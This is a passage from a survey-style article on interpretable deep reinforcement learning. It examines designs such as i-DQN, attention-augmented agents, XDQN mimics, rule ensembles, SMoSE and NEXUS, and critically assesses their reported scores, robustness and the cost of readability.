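The tests compared OC-GVF with a double DQN (a variant that reduces overestimated Q-values), random and hand-made GVFs, and an earlier method for discovering GVFs. Each agent had ten runs. In a grid world where the agent had to collect a red object (reward 5) and then a blue one (reward 10), the double DQN did slightly better when the objects stayed in place, but OC-GVF learned faster when they moved between episodes. OC-GVF also got more reward on average in the platform game CoinRun and the shooting game StarPilot when the level changed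 after every episode. But when all the agents could use their GVFs as inputs to the Q-network, the hand-made ones worked best.

The researchers interpreted the GVFs in the grid world by checking which object each slot had captured and drawing a heat map of each prediction. The prediction they labelled "Red Goal" was highest near the red object. This shows which object the prediction concerns, but not exactly what it measures, which might be distance, expected reward or a mixture that has no name. Slot attention also relies heavily on colour, so two objects of similar colours may share a slot, making even the object's name ambiguous.

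### Answers about the environment

A person might prefer to ask an agent questions, such as whether it can reach the loading dock within 20 steps. *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) presents QDIN, a network with separate modules for different kinds of question. One marks all the places within reach, another finds paths, a third compares goals and a fourth picks actions. The modules share the layers that process the state, which also take the question into account.

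The tests took place in grid worlds from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells, where actions always had the same effect. Reachability accuracy is the overlap between the predicted and correct sets of cells, divided by their combined area:

| Training | Reachability accuracy | Average error in path length | Correct comparisons | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.31 |
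| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% | 0.82 |

QDIN also correctly answered 73% of new combined questions, such as which cells are within reach of two different places, compared with 41% for a single network without specialized modules.

Zakershahrak sees the second row as evidence that knowledge and control need different internal representations. A simpler explanation is that this version never trained on reward, so its training did little to make it act well. Either way, the result shows that good answers don't explain an agent's actions, since this network predicted almost exactly where it could go and still chose badly.

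The answers also describe the environment rather than the policy. QDIN learns from correct answers that a program calculates from the rules of the grid. It can answer that the loading dock is within reach even if the robot has no tendency to go there. The action module doesn't receive the other modules' answers, so they don't directly affect its choice.

### Simulating the consequences on request

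If a program can simulate what an agent will do, the agent doesn't have to learn extra predictions. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes running the simulation only when a user asks for an explanation. The program needs a model of how actions change the environment, which it can learn separately. It also needs classifiers that translate states into concepts, such as "next to a trap".

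A user can ask why the agent goes up and then right, for example, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program turns the suggested route into a second policy:

Q(suggested) = Q(agent) + Q(question)

The added values favour the suggested actions near the current position and fade with distance, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. The program then simulates both policies and lists the consequences that differ.

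Van der Waa and colleagues illustrated this with a small grid containing traps, a forest and a monster. They did not test it on a standard benchmark, and they note that simulating several policies could take a lot of computation in large environments. The 82 people they surveyed preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole policy and gave plenty of information. The survey did not test whether these explanations helped people predict the agent's behaviour.

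In environments with some randomness, the simplest version of the method follows only the most likely sequence of events. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this can leave out many possible outcomes. In their taxi example, the taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. The most likely ten-move journey therefore has no traffic, but the chance of such a journey is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

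The agent doesn't use a simulation to choose its action, but a simulation can reveal when the agent's predictions are wrong. In the example of the boxes beyond room B, a simulation with an up-to-date model would show the extra bumps that the ESP robot fails to predict.

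## Can the internals of a Q-network be made readable?

Plans, state tables and predictions don't explain how a network computes a Q-value from a screen image. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, redesigned the last step of that computation. Their interpretable DQN (i-DQN) still processes the image with ordinary convolutional layers, but then calculates each Q-value by comparing their output with a small set of stored patterns. A second network can turn these patterns into pictures.

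### Keys with fixed values

The image layers compress the screen into a vector h of 256 numbers. Each action has 20 stored vectors of the same length, called keys, and each key has a value between −25 and 25 that stands for an amount of future reward. Annasamy and Sycara draw the 20 values at random before training, use the same ones for every action, and keep them fixed while training adjusts the keys.

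For each action, the agent takes the dot product of h with every key, which measures how well they match. A softmax then turns the products into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and the Q-value is the weighted average of the values:

wᵢ = exp(h · kᵢ) / [exp(h · k₁) + exp(h · k₂) + …]

Q = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Suppose the robot in room A has just three keys per action, with values 0, 1 and 2. For the right door, the dot products are 0, 0.69 and 2.83. Their exponentials are about 1, 2 and 17, so the weights are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85:

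Q(A, right) = 0.05 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 1.8

The weights contain information that the Q-value hides. The left door's Q-value of 1 could come from a weight of 1 on the middle key, or from weights of 0.5 on each of the other two. In the first case the robot is sure of getting 1, and in the second it expects either 0 or 2. The spread of the estimate distinguishes them:

U = √(w₁v₁² + w₂v₂² + … − Q²)

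This gives 0 in the first case and √(2 − 1) = 1 in the second. (Annasamy and Sycara print the terms in reverse order, which would require the square root of a negative number.) The agent takes the action with the highest Q + 0.01 × U, so it slightly favours actions it is unsure about.

### Four training losses

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four errors. The first is the Bellman error, the same as in a DQN.

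The second, the distributive error, applies to the attention weights themselves. Suppose that in room B the robot puts all its weight for going on on the key with value 2. Seen from room A, this is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. No key has that value, so the target divides the weight between the two nearest, with 0.2 on the value 1 and 0.8 on the value 2. The robot's current weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85 have the same average, so the Bellman error is 0, but the distributive error still pushes them towards 0, 0.2 and 0.8. (The spread would then be 0.4, although the reward is certain, because no single key has the right value.)

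The third is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the screen and the image a decoder network draws from h. After training, Annasamy and Sycara can give the decoder a key instead of h and get a picture of what that key might represent.

The fourth, the diversity error, keeps the agent from relying on a few keys. If A is a table with one row of attention weights for each state in a training batch, the error is the sum of the squared entries of AAᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix. For two states that each have all their weight on one key, the error is 0 if the keys are different and 2 if they are the same. In practice the error can't reach 0, because a batch has 32 states and each action has only 20 keys.

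The Bellman and distributive errors have a weight of 1, the reconstruction error 0.05 and the diversity error 0.01.

### Scores on eight Atari games

Annasamy and Sycara compared i-DQN with their own version of Double DQN after 10 million frames. The last two columns give published scores for agents that trained for up to 200 million:

| Game | i-DQN, 10M | Double DQN, 10M | Double DQN, final | Distributional DQN, final |
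|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 2,381 | 1,533 | 3,748 | 4,056 |
| Freeway | 28.8 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| Frostbite | 3,968 | 754 | 1,683 | 3,938 |
| Gravitar | 517 | 280 | 412 | 681 |
| Ms Pacman | 6,132 | 2,251 | 2,711 | 3,769 |
| Qbert | 19,138 | 10,227 | 15,089 | 16,956 |
| Space Invaders | 979 | 563 | 2,526 | 6,869 |
| Venture | 985 | 71 | 98 | 1,107 |

i-DQN was ahead in every game at 10 million frames, but the comparison can't show that the key store caused this. Double DQN explored by making random moves, which i-DQN did not, and these are training scores, so the random moves probably lowered them directly. i-DQN also borrowed its distributive error from distributional DQN, which has higher final scores than Double DQN in all eight games. A distributional DQN with the same exploration rule would have been a better comparison. Finally, each figure averages the best results from three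 runs, which flatters an agent whose scores fluctuate.

The results suggest that an agent can play well with this kind of last layer. Training took about twice as long as for Double DQN because of the additional losses.

When Annasamy and Sycara raised the weight on reconstruction in Ms Pacman to 0.5 and then to 5, the pictures became clearer but the scores fell to 3,245 and 3,013, which they describe as a drop of about 45%. One likely reason is that h has only 256 numbers, so storing the details needed to redraw the screen leaves less room for those needed to choose a move. Raising the weights on the Bellman and distributive errors to 10 also lowered the score, to 5,267, and left some pictures without any of the game's objects.

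### What the pictures show

In Ms Pacman, the decoded keys with a value of 25 contained yellow blobs in many places, which differed between actions. Annasamy and Sycara suspect that these are positions of Pac-Man that the agent memorized, so that if Pac-Man is in one of the places shown for "right", the agent goes right and expects a return of 25. In Space Invaders, the decoded keys seemed to show particular arrangements of the player's gun and the alien ships from training.

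The keys determine the Q-values exactly, but the decoded pictures may not represent the keys accurately. The decoder learned to redraw real screens and never received a key during training. To check the pictures, Annasamy and Sycara calculated which action the agent would take if it compared the screen with the pictures instead of h with the keys. In Ms Pacman, this action matched the agent's real choice at best 31% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine actions.

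Even 31% may be less impressive than it looks. Three of the nine actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's moves, so always guessing the most common action would be right at least a fifth of the time. On the other hand, the test may have been too crude to measure the pictures fairly. It used cosine similarity, which lies between 0 and 1 for ordinary images, so the softmax could give the best-matching picture at most 2.7 times the weight of the worst. In Ms Pacman, the unchanging maze would also make all the pictures look alike.

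### Testing for memorization

The pictures were still useful for forming hypotheses. If the agent had memorized positions, it should handle small changes badly, so Annasamy and Sycara made some by hand. In Ms Pacman, they left an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored it and repeated its old moves. Its attention weights were highly concentrated at first, which suggests that the image layers had not detected the pellet.

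In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked well against a triangular group of ships common in training. When the triangle was turned upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships. Another test combined several Ms Pacman screens into one that could not occur in the game, with Pac-Man in four places. The agent's attention strongly favoured all four corresponding actions, as though each key responded to its own part of the board regardless of the rest.

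These are selected examples, and Annasamy and Sycara do not report how often the agent failed. They also show a Double DQN failing in Ms Pacman, so the key store probably did not cause the problem. But both agents had trained for only 10 million frames and might have learned more general strategies if they had trained for longer.

A much larger study makes that explanation less likely. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, which rule out simple replay. They changed values in the games' memory to make more than 224 variations, most of them no harder than the originals. For example, all the cars stand still in one version of Freeway, and the shields move by one or three pixels in one version of Space Invaders.

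About 130 people practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a variation. On average, people did better on the variation in 13 of the games. The deep learning agents did much worse on the variation in most games. Even IMPALA, which adapted best, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. (One of the other agents is also called i-DQN but is an unrelated method.) The agents had clearly learned to rely on details that people ignore, though the results don't show that they had memorized whole screens.

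### Examples and concepts instead of decoded keys

A designer can avoid unreliable decoding by using real examples. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains an agent's behaviour by comparing it to prototypes chosen from the agent's training data. A person still has to work out which features of a prototype matter.

*Prism* (2026) describes agents for the board game Go that assign each position to one of a set of learned concepts and use that concept to choose a move. A direct test of whether a concept matters is to make the agent play random moves in every position assigned to it. Doing this for concept C16, which covered only 15.4% of positions, lowered the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it for C47, which covered 33%, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points. These results show in which positions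 good moves are important, but not what C16 means.

The DQN-based version of *Prism* appeared to play better than an ordinary DQN, but the paper attributes this to random moves that the ordinary DQN still made during testing. The i-DQN scores have the same kind of confound.

For teams of agents, *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes a Q-value for each concept. This is p times an "active" Q-value plus (1 − p) times an "inactive" one, where p is the network's estimate of the probability that the concept is active. The team's overall value is a weighted sum of the concepts' Q-values, plus a term that depends only on the state and so doesn't affect which actions look best. A person can see how much each concept adds to the team's value, but the network that estimates p remains opaque.

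### Replacing the network with trees

Kontogiannis and Vouros (2023), in *XDQN*, keep an ordinary Q-network during training but discard it afterwards. A second model, called the mimic, learns to reproduce the network's Q-values and then takes over as the policy. Unlike VIPER's trees, the mimic takes part in the network's own training, where it replaces the target network:

y = r + β · max Q_mimic(s′, a′)

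Kontogiannis and Vouros train a new mimic on recent experience every nine episodes, minimizing the squared difference between its Q-values and the network's. Each mimic approximates the network at one point in training, so a person can compare them to see how the influence of different inputs changes.

They tested XDQN on air traffic over Spain on three busy days in 2019, with about 6,700 flights a day. Each flight is an agent that observes 81 variables, such as the sectors it will cross, and can repeatedly add a delay of 0 to 10 minutes before take-off. The aim is to remove hotspots, where more flights want to use a sector than it can handle, without causing too much delay. The results are averages over five runs:

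| Day | Hotspots at start | Left by DQN | Left by XDQN | Average delay, DQN (minutes) | Average delay, XDQN (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 13.04 | 13.19 |
| 8 July | 79 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 11.40 | 11.73 |
| 14 July | 92 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.72 | 13.46 |

Kontogiannis and Vouros call the two methods similar, which is fair for the first two days, but on 14 July XDQN caused 26% more delay and left more hotspots. They started training from a network already trained on several days, including 5 and 8 July but apparently not 14 July, so the largest gap may be on the only day missing from that earlier training. Because they started from a trained network, the experiment also doesn't test their claim that XDQN can work without a well-trained one.

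It is also unclear how well the mimic manages traffic on its own. Kontogiannis and Vouros define performance as that of the Q-network trained with the mimic's targets, and they measure the mimic by its agreement with that network. The two chose the same action in 88%, 82% and 91% of cases on the three days. The mimic's average error was at most about 2 on Q-values of around 200, but an error of 2 can reverse the order of two actions with Q-values of 200 and 201.

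The mimic is not easy to read either. It is a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each up to 45 levels deep. Kontogiannis and Vouros acknowledge that this structure is hard to explain and use a separate method to calculate how much each input contributes to a Q-value. In one case, the main reasons for a two-minute delay instead of none were the sectors of the flight's first and last hotspots and the time it would spend in the last sector it crossed. That could help an air traffic controller, but post hoc methods also give this kind of explanation.

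Trees with a linear formula in each leaf were more readable but failed completely. Simple policies can work on easier problems, such as the seven classic environments where sets of rules matched or beat DQN in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

Another option is to make the network easier to imitate. Makris (2025), in *Explainable deep reinforcement learning via online mimicking*, trained boosted trees to copy a policy for continuous control, then adjusted the policy to bring it closer to the trees. In four environments, the policy and the trees became similar enough to be interchangeable. But making the policy easier to imitate also moved it away from the one that the same algorithm learned alone, and the difference grew with the complexity of the task.

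### Attention to parts of the screen

i-DQN's attention weights show which stored patterns match the whole screen. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, use attention to show which parts of the screen an agent relies on. Their agent learns a policy and a value for each state instead of Q-values.

Its image layers, which include a recurrent layer, divide the screen into a 27 × 20 grid and compute a key and a value for each location. A second recurrent network, which chooses the actions, produces four query vectors from its memory of the previous step. The agent compares each query with all 540 keys, converts the results into weights with the same softmax as i-DQN, and uses those weights to sum the values. The second network receives only the four resulting vectors, the queries, the previous action and the previous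 reward, so all its information about the current image passes through the attention step.

Each location also has a code for its position, so a query can pick out a type of object wherever it is, or whatever is at a certain place. In Space Invaders, the agent used its attention to place "tripwires" on both sides of its ship and dodged when a bullet crossed one. In Ms Pacman, its attention ran along the paths ahead of the player.

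This bottleneck did not generally lower scores. Over 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for the better of two agents without attention. Results varied by game, and in Chopper Command the agent reached 12% of the human level while the same agent without attention reached 5,885%. Making the queries independent of the agent's memory lowered the median from 541% to 275% in a test on seven games.

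Mott and colleagues tested whether attention affects behaviour by adding the image of a fish to a Seaquest screen at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent turned to the fish and fired. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. i-DQN did the opposite with the extra pellet, although this test is only one example.

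They also set every attention weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero. The agent then scored 88% of its usual score in Breakout, 89% in Ms Pacman, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, all within or close to the margin of error. The agent therefore gets most of its information from the bright areas of the map.

### What a bright area contains

The main objection to attention maps is that the weights apply to vectors computed by earlier layers, not to pixels. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) makes this point about text classifiers. By the time such a network attends to a word, the vector for that word also contains information from the rest of the sentence.

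The same can happen on a screen. Going by the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, each location combines information from a patch of the current frame about 36 pixels wide. At every step, the recurrent layer can also pass information to neighbouring locations, 8 pixels away, so information could cross the full width of the screen in about 20 steps. A bright spot on the paddle might therefore represent information about the ball. The cut-off test can't rule this out, because it only shows that the dark areas are unimportant after this mixing.

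In another test, Mott and colleagues let the agent play normally for more than 200 frames, then made a saliency map of the last frame by blurring it point by point. The saliency map matched the attention map well, so the pixels under the attention map's bright areas did matter. But blurring a single frame can't reveal information that the recurrent layer has carried over from earlier ones. They also say that the maps do not necessarily explain a decision fully.

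*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) casts further doubt on whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. In text classifiers, very different weights could produce almost the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on it. Simpler networks that did not mix the words beforehand did better on these tests. The result may not carry over to game-playing agents, but it is a reason to test each design, as Mott and colleagues did.

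Reducing the mixing may also reduce the score. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) compared two sets of image layers with built-in attention. The first gave coarse maps and performed about as well as the original agent, scoring 6,634 points in BeamRider (the original scored 6,949) and 624 in Breakout (618). The second used smaller patches and gave much sharper maps, but scored 866 in BeamRider and 532 in Breakout. Part of this drop came from summing the second network's features over the whole screen to fit it into memory, which discards their positions. Doing the same to the first network lowered its BeamRider score to 3,356.

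Even an importance map that highlights the right objects can mislead readers about how an agent uses them. Blüml and colleagues describe Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, and the agents had learned to use that paddle to judge the ball's height. They play worse if the opponent stops moving while the ball approaches them, even though the ball is no harder to hit.

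## How much performance does readability cost?

A readable design may lower an agent's score. It may also require more samples, computation or human labour, and it may work only on a narrow range of tasks. Reducing one of these drawbacks can increase another. For example, writing knowledge by hand takes labour but often reduces the number of samples the agent needs.

### Why a readable agent may score lower

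One reason a readable policy can perform worse is that its form can't express a good policy. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor 10 metres long. Its position x is measured in metres from the middle, negative on the left, and its ideal speed is 5 − |x|, so that it slows down towards both ends. No single formula of the form ax + b can produce this, because a straight line that gives 0 at both ends also gives 0 in the middle. Two formulas are enough if the policy uses 5 − x for the right half and 5 + x for the left half, choosing between them by the sign of x. This policy is longer but still easy to read.

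Another reason is that training may not find a good policy even if the form can express it. An agent with both formulas might use only one early in training, so the other would never improve. Koul and colleagues had this problem with Moore machine networks. For some Atari games, they got good networks only by converting recurrent policies, not by training the networks directly.

Built-in knowledge can speed up learning, which may partly explain why SDRL learned faster than the hierarchical DQN. Lyu and colleagues argue that writing the rules for this knowledge takes less work than it seems, because the rules carry over between very different tasks. For example, Taxi and Montezuma's Revenge both involve moving between places, being in the same place as an object and using it. The rules may carry over, but the object detectors were custom code for a single game.

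### The four designs side by side

The table summarizes the evidence from each design's own experiments:

| Cost | SDRL | Moore machine network | ESP model | i-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | Reached the maximum of 400 for one room | No loss in Pong, but at most 55% of the original score in Breakout | Level with DQN on two control tasks | Ahead of Double DQN in eight games, though the two explored differently |
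| Samples | Fewer than the hierarchical DQN | All those of the original network, plus recorded play | About as many as DQN on the two control tasks | 10 million frames, the same as Double DQN |
| Computation | A separate DQN for each subtask | Two extra networks and fine-tuning | An extra training target for every feature | About twice the training time |
| Human labour | Writing rules and object detectors | Interpreting unnamed states | Choosing up to 131 features | Interpreting 20 keys per action |
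| Largest task | One room of an Atari game | Whole Atari games | A StarCraft II mini-game with thousands of possible purchases | Whole Atari games |

We can't rank the designs by these scores. Moore machine networks and i-DQN have two test games in common, Freeway and Space Invaders. i-DQN scored higher in Freeway, although the Moore machine network matched the recurrent policy it came from. The best Moore machine network scored higher in Space Invaders, where i-DQN had trained for only 10 million frames. Both differences may reflect how well the underlying networks had learned the game.

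A comparison is more informative when a readable agent and a black-box agent learn the same task from the same inputs. Researchers have published several such comparisons since late 2024, though for other designs.

### Replacing the Q-network with rules

The rule ensembles of Yang and colleagues have no neural network. The agent has a short list of rules for each action, and each rule has a condition and a weight. An action's Q-value is the sum of the weights of its rules whose conditions hold. In Blackjack, for instance, one rule adds 0.349 to the Q-value of taking no more cards if the player's total is at least 20.

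Training resembles that of a DQN, with a replay buffer and an older copy of the model to set the targets. But the agent improves its Q-values by removing the rule with the smallest weight, adding a more useful one and recalculating all the weights. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling or it reaches a limit.

Yang and colleagues gave the agent ten rules per action and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which stores its values in a table, and with three neural agents (A2C, like PPO, is a standard algorithm for learning a policy directly):

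| Task | Rules | Q-table | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −147.7 | −149.0 | −147.5 | −157.2 | −150.4 |
| Cliff Walk | −13.0 | −13.0 | −13.0 | −14.6 | −101.3 |
| Taxi | −21.5 | 10.6 | 3.3 | – | −64.1 |
| Blackjack | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Postman, 4 × 4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 23.0 | −90.3 | 24.5 |
| Postman, 5 × 5 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 33.8 | 15.8 | −58.1 |
| Postman, 7 × 7 | 28.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 | 2.9 | −91.6 |

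(No strategy earns an average of 0.46 points per hand in Blackjack, so those figures are presumably the share of hands won.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that the rule-based agents perform at least as well as the neural agents. That is roughly right for six of the tasks but clearly wrong for Taxi, where DQN did much better. They attribute this gap to the fixed number of rules, which is plausible because the agent had only 60 rules, while a Q-table for the standard Taxi problem, with 500 states and six actions, holds 3,000 values.

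Only the Mountain Car experiments, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, compared different numbers of rules. Agents with ten rules per action earned the most reward, while those with 50 reached the goal most often. An agent with 50 rules per action could copy any ten-rule policy by giving the other 40 a weight of 0, so its lower reward must have come from training rather than a limit on the policies it could represent.

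The main weakness of this comparison is that most of its tasks don't need deep learning. The Q-table had the best average, or tied for it, in five of the seven. The results therefore can't show that rules could replace a neural network where one is necessary. Some of the neural agents also seem to have trained badly. PPO averaged −101 in Cliff Walk, where the best route scores −13. The tasks use a few numbers, such as a car's position and velocity, rather than images, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they presented these numbers to the networks.

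### Simple controllers for simulated robots

*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer match between readable and neural agents. Its policy works like the corridor robot with two formulas, but has eight "experts", each a linear formula that turns the robot's joint positions and velocities into motor torques. At every step, a linear router scores the experts, and the one with the highest score controls the robot. Training penalizes uneven use of the experts so that the router doesn't select only a few of them.

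They tested it on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, against neural policies of three sizes. All four learned from the same state variables, with the same algorithm (soft actor-critic, or SAC) and the same settings, for one million steps. The scores are averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes for each:

| Robot | SMoSE weights (used per decision) | SMoSE | Network with SMoSE's total size | Network with SMoSE's size per decision | Network with about 70,000 weights |
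|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1,872 (360) | 4,224 | 4,020 | 2,967 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 672 (168) | 2,816 | 3,224 | 3,076 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,808 (672) | 3,245 | 4,894 | 4,163 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,872 (360) | 7,310 | 8,992 | 7,214 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | 480 (144) | −5.5 | −4.0 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 360 (108) | 45 | 72 | 59 | 69 |

In both Ant and HalfCheetah, SMoSE scored 62% as much as the largest network, but for different reasons. In HalfCheetah, shrinking the network to SMoSE's total size lowered the score by about 2,800 points, and replacing it with linear experts lowered it by another 1,700, so most of the loss came from size. In Ant, shrinking the network lowered the score by about 360 points, and switching to linear experts lowered it by about 1,650 more. Part of the loss from the switch arose because training sometimes failed to find good policies, since Vincze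 and colleagues report that three of the ten training runs pulled the average down.

A larger network was not always better. In Hopper, the one with about 70,000 weights did worst of the four.

The readable form doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle in Swimmer. All the SAC agents did poorly, and a published PPO agent scored 93, while readable programs evolved in another study scored about 280. SMoSE beat these programs on the other five robots. But Vincze and colleagues read the scores of the rival readable methods off plots in earlier papers, so comparisons with those methods are much weaker. For one method, their table gives the same average and spread for Ant and HalfCheetah, presumably because of a copying error.

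They also found that increasing the number of experts from 8 to 32 raised the score from 2,816 to 3,329 in Hopper and from 7,310 to 7,970 in HalfCheetah. They chose eight because larger sets are harder to interpret, giving up about 500 points in Hopper and 660 in HalfCheetah.

Even eight experts are a lot to read. In Walker2d, each expert sets six torques, and the formula for one torque can combine five inputs after Vincze and colleagues leave out the small weights. The finished policy takes little compute to run because it uses only one expert at a time. Training still needs an ordinary neural network to estimate values, and took up to six hours per run on one processor.

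### Rules that choose among neural skills

NEXUS, in which short rules choose among neural skills, keeps more of the network. Emunds and colleagues compared three versions with the same kinds of skills and skill rewards. The first chooses a skill by rules alone, the second uses rules to narrow the options and a learned Q-value to decide among them, and the third uses a neural network alone. Comparing the first two with the third isolates the performance lost by using readable rules.

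The neural baselines were PPO and PQN, a variant of DQN that learns from many parallel copies of a game instead of a replay buffer. Every agent in this comparison received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Emunds and colleagues used six seeds and 200 million frames, and the NEXUS networks had only three layers of 64 units.

In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for the normal game and the second is for a simplified version without enemies or other threats. Progress in Kangaroo is the share of the level completed, and it can exceed 100%. NUDGE uses rules to choose single actions, BlendRL combines such rules with a neural policy, and SCoBots use decision trees. The SCoBots scores come from earlier publications.

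| Agent | Seaquest points | Divers collected | Kangaroo points | Kangaroo progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 → 0 | 6.7 → 4.7 | 550 → 150 | 33% → 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 → 0 | 4.8 → 4.0 | 950 → 339 | 47% → 41% |
| NEXUS, neural choice | 2,101 → 0 | 9.2 → 6.7 | 1,889 → 551 | 71% → 59% |
| NEXUS, rules only | 2,229 → 9,417 | 12.4 → 41.0 | 1,030 → 449 | 84% → 52% |
| NEXUS, rules plus a learned choice | 2,186 → 2,483 | 10.8 → 15.3 | 909 → 675 | 86% → 72% |
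| NUDGE | 47 → 113 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 1,522 → 1,967 | 110% → 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 → 24,756 | 15.8 → 55.6 | 1,956 → 1,944 | 102% → 118% |
| SCoBots | 1,055 → 0 | – | 2,777 → 0 | – |

In the normal games, choosing skills by rules reduced performance little or not at all. The rules-only version scored about as much in Seaquest as the version that chose skills with a neural network. In Kangaroo, it earned fewer points but got further through the level. The neural version's points varied so much between seeds that the difference in points may be due to chance.

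The lead over PPO and PQN is harder to interpret, because NEXUS also had a reward for each skill, and GPT-4o had drafted these rewards from the game manual. Emunds and colleagues therefore gave PQN the skill rewards too, combined in three different ways. PQN learned some of the skills but did not coordinate them, and it performed much worse than NEXUS. Dividing the task into skills therefore seems to help, apart from the extra rewards. Building NEXUS was not fully automatic, since people had to set thresholds, reorder the rules and rebalance the rewards.

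All of these agents play Seaquest only modestly well. The R2D2 agent that Danesh and colleagues analysed scored about 390,000 in the original game, although scores in the reimplementation used here may not be directly comparable. The experiment shows that readable rules can perform about as well as small networks given the same objects, which is a much lower standard than matching the best black-box agents.

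### When the game changes

Readable agents might make up for a lower score by coping better with unfamiliar situations. Blüml and colleagues tested this on their altered Atari games with several agents that received objects instead of pixels. SCoBots, whose decision trees use relations between objects, adapted best of all the agents tested. Their performance fell by about 20% overall, and by less than 30% in 9 of 15 games.

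Colour changes had very little effect on any of the object-based agents. This advantage comes from the inputs rather than from readability, since a neural network given the same objects has it too. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses for all the object-based agents. SCoBots failed completely in both of the simplified games in the table, falling to 0, which the average does not show.

Without enemies to shoot, an agent in Seaquest has to earn its points by rescuing divers, so the number of divers it rescues is a better measure of how well it adapts than its score. PQN declined only slightly, from 4.8 divers to 4.0, while the rules-only version of NEXUS improved from 12.4 to 41.

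This improvement comes from the rules. Under them, the agent fights if an enemy is close and otherwise rescues any available diver, so it spends its time on divers when there are no enemies. The version with a learned choice is always allowed to fight, and it collected only 15.3 divers, probably because its Q-values were still higher for fighting when there was nothing to fight.

In Kangaroo, the rules-only version lost 56% of its points and its progress fell from 84% to 52%, although Emunds and colleagues describe these losses as small. NUDGE and BlendRL held up much better. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the two systems' extensive hand-written logic. If so, the robustness depended on human labour. The same kind of logic did not help NUDGE much in Seaquest, where it scored only 47 points in the normal game.

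An agent that depends on objects also depends on the program that detects them. Emunds and colleagues simulated an unreliable detector by making it miss 10% of objects and adding small random errors to the rest. When the detector was unreliable only during testing, every agent did much worse in Seaquest, though the two versions with rules still rescued a fairly large number of divers. NEXUS did only slightly worse if it had also trained with the errors. In Kangaroo, the errors during testing improved performance, perhaps because they disrupted bad habits.

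### Larger tasks

NEXUS has also been useful in Crafter, a more open-ended game where a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights to survive. Over a billion training steps, it learned all five skills that a language model had proposed, while PQN concentrated on only some of them. Here too, the agents received a symbolic description of the world. The language model helped design the agent but did not choose its actions.

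The most realistic test took place on a working 5G mobile network. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained neural agents for two jobs, dividing radio capacity between types of traffic and deciding when a phone should switch to another cell. They then distilled each agent into a readable policy, using mathematical formulas for capacity and if-then rules for switching cells. Both policies use concepts that experts defined, such as the load on a cell.

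The readable policies earned 78% of the neural agent's reward for dividing capacity and 87% for switching cells. They also outperformed a decision tree and another symbolic method that Lu and colleagues distilled from the same recordings. The mobile network was a test installation in one building with 14 smartphones, and each of the five runs lasted 10,000 decisions, or about 83 minutes.

These policies don't reduce the number of training samples needed, because each learns by imitating a neural agent that must be trained first. Small neural networks calculate the value of each concept, so a person can read the rule about a cell's load but not how the load was calculated. A safety layer can also correct an action or replace it with one that worked in a similar situation, so the formulas and rules don't always determine the final action.

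## Do these explanations help people?

People may like an explanation, or it may help them better predict what an agent will do, find a fault, or judge when to rely on the agent. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a user could find the ESP robot's chart clear and correctly predict that the robot will go right, but trust the robot too much because they don't realize it has no information about the boxes beyond room B.

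Researchers seldom test whether these explanations help people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers included user studies. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) adds that studies with participants often record only the participants' opinions, such as how confident they feel.

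### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

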